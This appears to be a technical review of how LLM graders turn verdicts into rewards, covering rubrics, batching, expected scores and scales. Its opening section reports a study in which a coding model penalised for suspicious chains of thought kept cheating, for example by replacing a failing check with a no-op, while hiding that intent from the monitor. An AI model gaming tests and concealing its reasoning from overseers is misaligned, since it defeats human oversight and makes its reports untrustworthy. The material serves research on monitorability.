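### Why laboratories keep the chain out of the reward

Developers would have a reason to hide the chain of thought from the grader even if it never fooled the grader. Reasoning models often openly state what they are about to do, including when they plan to cheat, and a policy that loses reward for such statements can learn to stop making them.

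OpenAI tested this on coding tasks. First it had GPT-4o monitor a model's chains of thought during training without affecting the reward. GPT-4o caught far more cheating than a monitor that saw only the model's actions. OpenAI then lowered the reward whenever the monitor flagged a chain of thought. The model trained with this penalty cheated less often and completed more tasks honestly than a comparison model, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of that cheating. In one example, the model considered ordinary debugging ideas in its chain of thought, then replaced a failing check with a line that does nothing.

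OpenAI notes that this trick worked only because the monitor in that experiment was given the chain of thought and not the edit. A grader that reads the actions could still catch it, but the developer could no longer rely on the chain of thought as an early warning, which matters most when the actions are thousands of lines long. OpenAI therefore advises against strong training pressure on chains of thought. It suggests using a separate model to summarise or clean up the reasoning if users are going to see it. OpenAI also hid the policy's chain of thought from the grader in *Deliberative Alignment*.

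Anthropic reports a similar rule, with two exceptions. First, it filtered some training examples, taken from earlier models' transcripts, with tools that could read the chains of thought. Second, a technical error gave the reward code access to the chains in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes, all of them in computer use, office work and a few science and engineering tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed the models' reasoning, but thinks it plausible that it affected their ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

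Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to an earlier, smaller leak during the training of Opus 4.6, and argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after finding it. According to the brokerage Webull, Anthropic later reported that the leak affected at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with new controls meant to bring it below 0.1%. Such an error doesn't stop the training run or produce strange rewards, so it can go unnoticed for a long time. One simple test is to plant an unusual phrase in a sample chain of thought and search the finished grading prompt for it.

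*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that training can still influence the chain when the reward isn't computed from it, as when the chain is hidden from the grader. This is presumably because the same weights produce both the chain and the answer.

Some kinds of training pressure on the chain of thought may help a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to maximise the mutual information between chain and output, which measures how much the chain reveals about what the model does next. In three models with degraded chains, this restored most or all of the performance a monitor had lost. The method favours chains that match the model's behaviour, whereas OpenAI's penalty favoured chains without signs of cheating. Anwar and colleagues propose their method as a separate training stage that would extend the practice of protecting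 chains from direct pressure, so it is not a reason to show the chain to an ordinary grader.

### One overall score or a sum of criteria

The grader can give the answer a single mark for overall quality, or a separate verdict on each criterion of a rubric. In the second case, code combines the verdicts. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, use a common formula:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of the positive weights)

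Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, so an answer with one of those faults loses credit. An answer that meets every positive criterion and has none of the faults scores 1.

One rubric from the medical dataset of Gunjal and colleagues is for a question that asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. By the standard formula he needs 780 milliequivalents (mEq) in total, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose the policy writes two answers. One recommends 150 mEq and explains the risk but shows no calculation. The other correctly calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it, without a warning.

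| Criterion | Weight | Cautious answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the dose formula | 5 | not met | met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 5 | met | not met |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 4 | met | not met |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | 3 | not met | half met |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | not met | met |
| Reads the base deficit as a reason for caution | 2 | not met | not met |
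| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | not met | met |

The positive weights add up to 22. The cautious answer earns 5 + 4 = 9 points and scores 0.41. The full-dose answer earns 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 points and scores 0.32 if the grader fails it on the half-met criterion. If the grader passes it, it earns 10 points and scores 0.45, so one lenient verdict ranks the riskier answer above the cautious one.

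The weights matter too. For their own training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are worded so that avoiding the fault earns credit. The cautious answer then scores 0.49, correctly but only slightly above the full-dose answer's maximum of 0.45. Under the instructions for writing these rubrics, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but in the sum it only loses that criterion's weight.

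The denominator is the same for every answer to a question, so it cancels when group-relative training divides by the standard deviation. It still affects averages across questions and training without this division.

Criteria with negative weights also need consistent wording. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric describes a fault, so an answer with that fault meets the criterion and loses a point. A chemistry rubric from the companion science dataset also gives its pitfall a weight of −1, but words it as a requirement to avoid a mistake. Under a literal reading, an answer that avoids the mistake meets the criterion and loses a point.

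Gunjal and colleagues compared the sum with a simpler method, in which GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave one score from 1 to 10. Policies trained on this single score performed best overall. They also outperformed policies trained on a 1-to-10 score given without a rubric, by up to a relative 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune. Summing verdicts on four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, worked less well because generic criteria miss what a particular question requires.

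The comparison doesn't show why the single score did better. The grader saw all the criteria together and could weigh them against each other, so it could have given the full-dose answer a much lower score for its one serious fault. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, which may have favoured policies trained on its overall scores.

Rubrics helped the weaker grader more. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the grader, policies scored 26.7% when the grader had the rubric and 22.0% when it didn't. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. The exact weighting seems to matter less than which criteria are included. In another set of runs, removing the importance labels changed the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

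Separate verdicts can also help divide the reward among the words of an answer. *Grad2Reward* measures how strongly each word influenced the grader's "true" on a criterion and divides the reward accordingly, while the ordinary method gives every word the same advantage. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained this way scored 68.9 on ResearchQA, a test of scholarly questions, compared with 65.9 for the ordinary method. The calculation needs the grader's internal gradients, so it can't use graders that are available only through a commercial service.

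### How many criteria in one call

Judging each criterion in a separate call takes a lot of compute. The medical rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues average 7.5 criteria, so grading 16 answers to one question this way takes about 120 calls, compared with 16 if each call includes the whole rubric and asks for a list of verdicts.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group as *Grad2Reward*, measured the drawbacks of this saving. The researchers trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, with two graders, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the stronger GPT-OSS-20B. They used the medical and science datasets of Gunjal and colleagues, with about 17,000 and 16,400 training questions after removing duplicates. The policy wrote eight answers to each question, and the weighted formula turned the grader's verdicts into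 rewards. In the standard set-up, the grader judged one criterion per call, writing a short critique and then a verdict of true or false. Other runs each changed one feature of this set-up, such as the form of the verdict or the position of the critique.

Each medical policy was tested on HealthBench and on 500 held-out questions from its own dataset. The science policies were tested on ResearchQA and another 500 held-out questions. Two policies, two graders and four tests give 16 comparisons for each change, but these are not fully independent because each trained policy supplies two of the scores. GPT-OSS-120B, which was not used to produce the training rewards, graded all the tests. It belongs to the same family as one of the training graders and may share some of its preferences.

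Two statistics describe how well the rewards separate the answers in a group. The tie rate is the share of pairs of answers with identical rewards, averaged over groups. If six of eight answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs tie, a rate of 53.6%. The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which all eight rewards are equal. Training on the example group does nothing to distinguish its six best answers, even though the group isn't uniform.

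Zhang and colleagues also checked the verdicts themselves on a fixed set of answers. They treated the majority vote of GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as correct, so "accuracy" here means agreement with stronger models, not with people.

Batched grading scored higher than grading one criterion per call in only 6 of the 16 comparisons. Its gains were between 0.001 and 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its largest losses were between 0.02 and 0.04. Averaged over all 16, batching lowered the score by about 0.008. The table shows the science runs, with the result for one criterion per call before each arrow and the batched result after it.

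| Policy | Grader | Tie rate | Uniform groups | ResearchQA | Held-out science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 32.5% → 57.0% | 4.7% → 25.3% | 0.371 → 0.332 | 0.302 → 0.306 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-OSS-20B | 32.8% → 32.7% | 6.4% → 6.6% | 0.383 → 0.362 | 0.334 → 0.335 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-3B | 26.3% → 63.6% | 2.6% → 33.8% | 0.558 → 0.547 | 0.516 → 0.494 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-OSS-20B | 28.9% → 35.9% | 4.3% → 7.6% | 0.557 → 0.562 | 0.522 → 0.521 |

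With the small grader, batching left between a quarter and a third of the science groups with no training signal. In medicine, the same grader's tie rate rose by only three or four percentage points. Ties can't explain all the losses. In the second row, the ResearchQA score fell by 0.021 while the tie rate barely changed. In the first row, the share of uniform groups rose fivefold, but the held-out score did not fall.

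The small grader was also more lenient when it judged criteria in a batch. It accepted more of the criteria that answers met, but also more that they didn't. Its rate of "true" verdicts rose at every position in the rubric, and rose much more for early and middle criteria than for those near the end. This counts against the explanation that the grader keeps answering "true" once it has done so several times in a row, because leniency should then increase down the list. GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

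So batching may be a reasonable way to save money with a capable grader. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy and grader, each method won two of the four tests. *Rubrics as Rewards* had success with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, but this doesn't contradict the losses with smaller models, because GPT-4o-mini gave one overall mark for the whole rubric instead of a list of verdicts. Neither study compared an overall mark with a list of verdicts using the same grader.

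### How strictly to read a criterion

Even a clear criterion can leave the grader to decide how much evidence is enough. The standard prompt of Zhang and colleagues gives rules for some common cases. If a criterion has several parts, the answer must satisfy all of them. If it introduces examples with "such as" or "including", the answer need not give every example. If it describes a fault, the grader must report whether the fault is present, not whether the answer is good, so a concise answer gets "false" on a criterion about being too wordy.

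Zhang and colleagues graded the same answers with three versions of the prompt to see how much the verdicts depended on strictness. The neutral version was the one used in training. The conservative version added that a condition counts as met only if the grader can observe it directly in the answer, and that indirect or ambiguous support counts as a failure. Under the permissive version, the grader could also accept conditions that the answer as a whole reasonably supports, even if it never states them word for word. They measured how often a verdict stayed the same under all three.

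Batching made the verdicts more sensitive to the wording in six of eight settings. Ratings from 0 to 10 were steadier than true-or-false verdicts in seven of eight, but a one-point shift in a rating counts as only a tenth of a reversed verdict in this measure. Verdicts were also steadier when the grader gave them before the critique instead of after it, which is the standard order.

Zhang and colleagues did not train policies with the conservative and permissive prompts, so their test can't show which prompt produces a better policy. In group-relative training, a criterion affects the policy only when some of the eight answers meet it and others don't, because subtracting the group's average removes any amount that every reward shares. Criteria that the policy already satisfies loosely therefore have no effect under permissive wording, and neither do criteria that it can't yet satisfy in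 full under conservative wording. The most useful level of strictness depends on the policy and may rise as the policy improves.

Rewriting a criterion can work better than adjusting the strictness. The bicarbonate rubric has a criterion that requires both the calculation and the reduced dose, and which of the two answers ranked higher depended on how the grader scored an answer with only the calculation. Splitting the criterion into two worth 1.5 each means the grader no longer has to decide this. The cautious answer then earns credit for the reduced dose and scores 0.48, and the full-dose answer earns credit for the calculation and scores 0.39.

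## Turning a verdict into a number: labels, stated scores and expected scores

Before a grader writes its verdict, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the grader must give a score from 1 to 5, it might put 55% on "4" and 45% on "3". The software then picks one token, say "4", and the reply contains only that number. The code that computes the reward can use either the reply or the probabilities, and the two sometimes rank answers differently.

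### Four ways to read the reward

Let p(s) be the probability of verdict s, and let v(s) be the value that the developer gives it. The simplest reading is the most likely score, or mode, which ignores all the other probabilities. With labels, the grader returns a verdict such as "met" or "partly met", and a table turns it into v(label). The expected score uses every verdict the grader might have given:

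expected score = sum over all s of v(s) × p(s)

On a numerical scale, v(s) is usually s, so the expected score is the mean of the distribution. The last option is to ask the grader the same question several times, sampling tokens according to their probabilities, and average the values. This average converges on the expected score as the number of calls grows.

The table shows three example answers to one question, each graded from 1 to 5. The last two columns give the advantages if these three answers form the whole group.

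| Answer | Probabilities | Most likely score | Expected score | Advantage, most likely | Advantage, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% on 3, 55% on 4 | 4 | 3.55 | −0.71 | −0.54 |
| B | 55% on 4, 45% on 5 | 4 | 4.45 | −0.71 | +1.40 |
| C | 40% on 1, 60% on 5 | 5 | 3.40 | +1.41 | −0.86 |

A and B have the same most likely score, but almost half the probability is on 3 for A and on 5 for B, so their expected scores differ by 0.9. C ranks first by one of these scores and last by the other, so the choice of score determines whether training moves the policy towards C or away from it.

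It isn't obvious which treatment of C is right. The answer may contain a surprising claim that makes it excellent if true and worthless if false. Whether it should get a higher reward than A's steady 3.55 depends on how much the developer values each score. Suppose the table values a 5 at 1, a 4 at 0.5 and anything lower at 0. The expected values are then 0.275 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.60 for C, so C now ranks above A. Using the raw scores assumes that the step from 1 to 2 matters as much as the step from 4 to 5.

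*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected score has the smallest average squared error if the grader's probabilities match the frequencies with which people would give each score. For answer A, the average squared error would be 0.45 for the most likely score, 4, and 0.25 for the expected score, 3.55. The most likely score is the better choice if only exact matches count. Both results require calibrated probabilities, which a general-purpose model with a grading prompt is not guaranteed to produce.

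The expected score still discards information. Liu and colleagues point out that, on a scale of 1 to 3, a grader that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3 gives the same expected score as one that puts all of it on 2. This can't happen with only two possible verdicts, because one probability determines the other.

Expected scores also work for rubrics. In the bicarbonate example, the riskier full-dose answer overtook the cautious one if the grader passed a half-met criterion worth 3 points. If p is the probability of "met" on that criterion and the other verdicts are certain, the full-dose answer earns 7 + 3p points against the cautious answer's 9, so it leads only when p exceeds two thirds. If the score uses the most likely verdict instead, the full-dose answer gains all 3 points and takes the lead once p exceeds one half.

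### When a number is a label

The scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 in OpenAI's sample prompt work as labels because the prompt defines each one. For example, an answer similar in meaning to the reference gets 0.5. The developer could have the grader output "similar" instead and use a table to convert that label to 0.5. The reward would be the same unless the new wording changed how the grader judged answers.

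If the prompt only asks for a quality score between 0 and 1, nothing defines the difference between 0.73 and 0.76. An expert can check whether an answer is "similar in meaning" to the reference, but can't check whether 0.73 was the correct score. A free decimal also leaves the grader to choose both the verdict and its value. With labels, the developer sets the values in a table, so lowering the value of a partial match from 0.5 to 0.3 takes one edit, and old verdicts remain usable.

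Many common scales lie between these cases. On a scale of 1 to 10 with descriptions only at the ends, a 7 is better than a 6, but the prompt doesn't describe what makes it better.

### From G-Eval to a direct comparison

G-Eval, a 2023 method for evaluating generated text, made the expected score popular. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the grader first writes its own steps for evaluating a quality such as the coherence of a summary. It then receives those steps with the text, and software averages the scores 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the grader assigns to each, and divides the result by 5.

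In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) used a general-purpose model to supply the reward directly during reinforcement learning. This method, which they called direct-RLAIF, outperformed ordinary RLAIF, which uses a separate reward model. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) treated reward modelling as next-token prediction. The grader judges whether a solution is correct, and the probability it assigns to "yes" is the score. This is an expected score with v(yes) = 1 and v(no) = 0. Su and colleagues likewise used a grader's confidence as the reward across several subjects, to make training more robust to noise and ambiguity.

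G-Eval and direct-RLAIF both pointed to the benefits of the mean but did not compare it with the mode. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) made that comparison. Its four graders scored answers from 1 to 9 or chose between them, with and without writing out their reasoning first. The test used 2,985 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which the human judges were unanimous. Each pair had a known better answer, and a correct ranking earned one point and a tie half a point.

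The mean did better than the mode in 92 of 120 cases. The table shows each grader's accuracy when scoring answers one at a time without reasoning, with the mode before each arrow and the mean after it.

| Grader | RewardBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.0% → 88.0% | 80.5% → 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2% → 79.3% | 71.9% → 81.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.7% → 72.1% | 66.2% → 74.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 66.0% → 75.2% | 73.5% → 81.6% |

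Ties explain most of the mean's advantage over the mode (the most likely score). On RewardBench, GPT-4o's modes tied on 17% of pairs, and the mean was higher for the better answer in 72% of those. Since a tie counts as half correct, breaking these ties adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or 3.7 percentage points, to accuracy, out of a total gain of 4.0. For Llama, the same calculation gives 6.7 of 7.1 points. When the mode didn't tie, it was about as accurate as the mean.

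Using a finer scale to avoid ties didn't help when the grade was GPT-4o's most likely score. With 99 possible scores instead of 9, GPT-4o tied on 20% of pairs and its accuracy fell to 81.7%. The finer scale did help when the grade was the mean rounded to the nearest whole score, with ties falling from 16% to 3% and accuracy rising from 85.2% to 86.5%. So the extra resolution was in the probabilities, which the most likely token alone didn't capture.

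Wang and colleagues also tried a more cautious score, the mean minus a measure of how far the scores spread below it. In the worked example this gives 3.18 for A, 4.12 for B and 1.88 for C, so C, the answer with split scores, ends up well below the other two. The change improved accuracy on RewardBench only slightly, from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama.

None of these tests involved training a policy, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. The 120 cases also overlap heavily, because the same four graders read the same pairs in several formats. A single policy's answers are similar to each other, so ties would be more common. That favours the expected score, but more of the small differences between expected scores could be noise.

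### Different scores on repeat calls

Many developers call the grader once, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use whatever score comes back instead of taking the most likely token or reading the probabilities. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured how much such scores vary. Twelve graders scored answers to 5,000 prompts, ten times per answer, without a reference answer. Even for the most consistent graders, only 70% to 80% of the scores matched the grader's most common score for that answer. For Prometheus and Llama 8B, two of the smaller graders, the figure was 40% to 50%.

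Group-relative training amplifies this variation. Suppose four equally good answers all have A's probabilities, 45% on 3 and 55% on 4. Their expected scores are equal. But if the software samples one score for each answer, the four scores will not all match 87% of the time, and the algorithm will then reinforce some answers and discourage others even though they are equally good.

Part of this noise cancels over many updates. When the algorithm only subtracts the group mean, as in Dr. GRPO, the average update from single sampled scores equals the update from expected scores. If the algorithm also divides by the standard deviation, the two are no longer equal, because the noise changes the standard deviation too.

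Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always pick the most likely token, which removes nearly all the variation. It also removes information about how close the decision was. A and B would both get a 4 every time, so the reward wouldn't reflect the difference between them.

Averaging the scores from several calls is better, but the number of calls needed depends on the answers. With one sampled score each, B beats A 70% of the time and ties 30% of the time. A and C are much harder to tell apart, because their expected scores differ by only 0.15 and C sometimes scores 1 and sometimes 5. Each answer would need about 730 calls for that gap to be twice the standard error. Reading the probabilities gives the expected score in one call.

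Single scores also tend to cluster. Several of the graders tested by Girrbach and colleagues gave most answers a high score, and Qwen2.5 70B's average was between 7 and 8 out of 10 even for rejected answers. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B agreed with GPT-4's preference on 50.1% of pairs, gave both answers the same score on 42.5% and reversed the order on 7.4%. A scale of 1 to 10 reduced ties to 27.1% but raised reversals to 11.7%. A reversal isn't always a mistake, since GPT-4's preference may itself be wrong.

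Scores can also conflict with the same grader's direct comparisons. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) counted a conflict when the comparison favoured the lower-scored answer, called a tie between answers with different scores, or picked a winner between answers with equal scores. With Llama 3.1 70B as the grader, 23.3% of pairs conflicted. Their method asks for a score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100, takes the expected score and converts it back to the original range. This reduced conflicts to 14.9%.

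Part of that reduction follows from the definition, because equal scores always conflict with a comparison that has a winner. Even breaking ties at random would remove some conflicts. *TrustJudge* reports that accuracy also held up or improved, which random tie-breaking wouldn't explain. It also recommends a small tolerance, so that nearly equal scores count as ties. In training, this would stop the algorithm from turning a gap of 0.01 into a full-sized advantage, but it would also remove some real gaps.

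### Confidence is not degree

A 0.7 probability of "correct" describes the grader's uncertainty, not how good the answer is. If the task is to find the next prime after 90, for example, 97 is correct and any other answer is wrong. If the grader's probabilities are calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives a 0.7 are correct.

Essays of very different quality can also get the same probability. If the question is whether an essay is acceptable, a grader might give a 99% probability of "yes" to both a competent but dull essay and a brilliant one, because both are clearly acceptable. The probability doesn't measure how far above that threshold each essay is. Measuring degree requires a prompt with several levels and a description of what separates them. Even then, an expected score mixes degree with confidence. A's 3.55 comes from a choice between neighbouring levels, and C's 3.40 comes from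 uncertainty over whether the answer is excellent or terrible.

Girrbach and colleagues compared the two kinds of question directly. In one test, graders scored 22 models' answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers compared the resulting order with a ranking by GPT-5 mini. In another, they compared the scores with individual ratings by people or GPT-4. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

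| Grader | Ranking: stated score | Ranking: expected score | Ranking: P("yes") | Ratings: stated score | Ratings: expected score | Ratings: P("yes") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

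For every grader, a stated score from 1 to 10 matched individual ratings better than the probability of "yes" did. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to the probabilities clustering near 0 or 1. The expected score gave the best rankings for three of the four graders, and ranking is the task closest to what group-relative training needs. But Qwen3 14B's expected scores ranked answers worse than chance, even though its stated scores worked normally. The expected score matched individual ratings no better than a stated score did, perhaps because those ratings were mostly whole numbers from 1 to 5.

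Values that cluster near 0 and 1 can still rank answers usefully. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters solve mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions. Between 68% and 96% of the probabilities of "yes" were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Even so, Qwen2.5 7B on GSM8K gave a randomly chosen correct solution a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time, counting ties as half. Using only the yes-or-no verdict, the figure was 58%. Across all six combinations of model and dataset, the figure ranged from 70% to 87% using probabilities and from 52% to 70% using verdicts.

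Those tests depend only on the order of the values, but training also depends on the gaps between them. Four answers with probabilities of 0.999, 0.998, 0.997 and 0.996 get advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, the same as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 would. If the last value is 0.02 instead, the other three all get about +0.58. Small differences in confidence between good answers can therefore have almost no effect on training in one group and a very large effect in the next. That may be acceptable in mathematics, where the main aim is to separate right from wrong, but it is a poor way to teach a policy to write better essays.

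### Reading the probabilities in practice

To compute an expected score, the developer has the grader reply with only the score and reads the probability of each possible score at that position. Each score should be a single token, so single digits are the safest choice. Some models split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0". On a scale of 1 to 10, the code would then count the probability of a 10 as the probability of a 1, and the best answers would get the lowest rewards.

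Wider scales work if the model has a token for every number. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) had GPT-4o score answers from 0 to 100 for how well they matched human values. In its example, a 60% probability of 30 and a 40% probability of 40 give an expected score of 34.

Some of the probability usually falls on tokens that aren't scores, so the code should divide each valid score's probability by the total for all valid scores. Suppose the grader gives 30% to "3", 50% to "4" and 20% to words such as "The". Without the division, the expected score is 0.9 + 2.0 = 2.9, which is lower than both valid scores. Dividing by 0.8, the total probability of the valid scores, gives 3.63. If the code skips this step, an answer can lose reward just because the grader was more likely to begin its reply with a sentence. Sources differ on whether G-Eval includes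 the division. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes it in the formula, while *TrustJudge* criticises G-Eval for leaving it out.

*TrustJudge* describes converting the probabilities into logits, the raw values behind them, before applying the usual exponential, but its printed formula applies the exponential to the probabilities themselves. On a scale of 1 to 5, code that followed the printed formula would give every score some weight and pull all the results towards the middle. A would score 3.12 and B 3.30, a gap of 0.18 instead of 0.90.

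A low total before division is a warning that the grader isn't following the prompt. If the valid scores have only 5% of the probability between them, dividing by that total still produces an ordinary-looking score. Prometheus, a model trained to grade, failed completely in the expected-score tests of Girrbach and colleagues because it didn't follow the prompt for a bare score. They attribute Qwen3 14B's failure to poorly calibrated probabilities. For such models, they trained a small classifier on the grader's internal activations. This raised Qwen3 14B's ranking correlation to 0.46, but it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals.

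Finding the valid tokens also takes care, because a verdict may begin with a space or a capital letter, and each version is a separate token. Gulati and Wunder found that a loose rule for "no" matched 765 tokens in one model's vocabulary, including "November". The mistake made almost no difference in their tests because the grader gave the wrong tokens very little probability where the verdict belongs.

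Some commercial interfaces return only the 20 most likely tokens. This limit hardly affected yes-or-no verdicts in Gulati and Wunder's tests, where at most 7 of 4,883 answers in any test had neither verdict among the top 20. The limit is more likely to matter on a scale of 0 to 100, because many possible scores could fall outside the list if the grader's probabilities are widely spread.

If the interface returns no probabilities, the developer has to estimate them by sampling. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) ran G-Eval 20 times for each answer, which would take 320 calls per question for a group of 16 answers. The temperature has to be 1, as it was in that study, because at lower temperatures the more likely scores come up too often. At 0.5, the averages for A and C would converge on 3.60 and 3.77 instead of 3.55 and 3.40, which reverses their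 order.

All of this assumes the grader gives its score immediately. If the grader reasons first, its score probabilities depend on the chain of thought it wrote, which usually concentrates them on fewer scores.

### Choosing the scale, and training the grader to use it

The range of scores also changes the reward. Liu and colleagues tested five ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, on tasks such as summarising, dialogue and translation. Each range was the best for at least one of the 30 combinations of grader and dataset. In most of the runs, the expected score correlated better with human ratings than the most likely score did, so using the expected score was a more dependable choice than using any particular range.

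A developer could choose the range by testing each one on answers that people have already scored. In a further study of 24 combinations, doing this with a small validation set gave an average correlation of 0.187 on new answers, compared with 0.149 for a fixed scale of 1 to 5 and 0.181 for 1 to 10. Choosing the best setting for each combination in hindsight would have given 0.257. Validation was therefore an improvement over always using 1 to 5, but added little over always using 1 to 10.

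Liu and colleagues also checked how much information each reading preserves by training a small model to combine the scores of six graders. The model's correlation with human ratings was 0.263 using only the most likely scores, 0.310 using only the expected scores and 0.367 using both. Adding further summaries of the probabilities raised it to 0.378, an increase that could be due to chance. The most likely score therefore adds information to the expected score. C's case suggests why, since a most likely score of 5 and an expected score of 3.40 together show that the grader's probabilities are split.

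Part of the difficulty is that language models learn scores as words. In ordinary fine-tuning, if the correct score is 5, a grader gets the same penalty for moving probability to 4 as for moving it to 1. Reinforcement learning that rewards only exact matches has the same fault. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, train graders to treat scores as quantities instead. The grader reasons, and software then takes the expected score over the digits 0 to 9. The grader's own reward during this training is

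reward = −(expected score − correct score)² + λ × log p(correct score)

where λ sets the weight of the second term, which favours putting probability on the exact score. Consider two graders when the correct score is 5. One splits its probability evenly between 4 and 5, and the other between 1 and 5. Each has a 50% chance of an exact match, so a reward for exact matches treats them alike. Their expected scores are 4.5 and 3, with squared errors of 0.25 and 4.

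Because this reward depends on the grader's own probabilities, *REAL* updates the model in two ways. It improves the chain of thought through trial and error, as in other reinforcement learning, and corrects the final score directly, since the right value is known. *REAL* also proves that the prediction with the smallest squared error has the highest possible Pearson correlation with the correct scores, which is a common measure of a grader's quality.

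On Qwen3-32B, the method raised the average Pearson correlation by 0.183 over the original model and by 0.084 over a version fine-tuned with an earlier method that also treated scores as quantities. The new method needs a large set of answers with trusted scores, which is much of the labelling work that prompted graders were supposed to avoid. The gains were measured on fixed benchmark answers, not on answers from a policy that adapts to the grader.

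## Whether a stated number can replace a label

A number works as a label if the prompt defines what it means. Choosing between a label and a stated number therefore usually means deciding both how many different verdicts the grader can give and whether the prompt explains each one.

In training, a number can replace a label if it ranks answers in the same order, separates them at least as finely and produces at least as good a policy. Most of the relevant experiments compare graders that have few possible verdicts with graders that have many, so they show more about the effect of adding verdicts than about the value of defining them.

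### Whether both put answers in the same order

The scale a prompt asks for can affect how highly a grader rates an answer, as well as the units of the score. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen numerical scales. They kept the rest of the prompt fixed and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. On twelve of the scales, 14.2% of scores differed by more than 10 points from the score the same answer got on the thirteenth, a scale of 0 to 5. Scores changed more on tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, than on tasks with a checkable answer.

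Rounding explains some of this, because whole scores from 0 to 5 are 20 points apart after conversion, so rounding can shift a score by up to 10. Some of the rest may be ordinary variation between calls. But unusual ranges had a much larger effect. On a scale of 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points, probably because the grader was giving good answers the whole number 7, which is only 80% of the way up that range.

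Scores can shift in level without changing order, and a shift that is the same for every answer doesn't affect group-relative training. This matters for interpreting *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *npj Artificial Intelligence*), in which twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from six benchmarks on three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.840 on 0 to 100 and 0.805 on 0 to 10.

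Their measure, the intraclass correlation, requires the grader's scores to match people's scores. Suppose people give three answers 2, 3 and 4, and a grader gives them 3, 4 and 5. The order and the gaps are identical, but the intraclass correlation is only 0.67. The advantage of the 0–5 scale may therefore come partly from matching how high or low people score overall, which this kind of training doesn't need.

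The best scale also varied across the six benchmarks, each represented by only 25 items. The 0–5 scale was ahead on four, 0–100 on sentence similarity, and 0–10 on MT-Bench. The study did not test labels, and because raters could use fractions on every scale, it changed the range of the numbers without limiting how many different scores they could give.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, did compare labels with numbers. Their subject was data selection, in which a grader scores a pool of existing answers and developers fine-tune a model on the best ones. They took 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts and had three graders score all of them in five formats. In three of the formats, the grader read one answer at a time and replied in one of these ways:

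- accept or reject
- a rating from 1 to 5, with a name for every point from "very poor" to "excellent"
- a number from 0 (unusable) to 100 (flawless)

In the other two, the grader compared the answer with either one fixed answer or every other answer to the same prompt. The graders could not reason before grading, and the software always took the most likely token.

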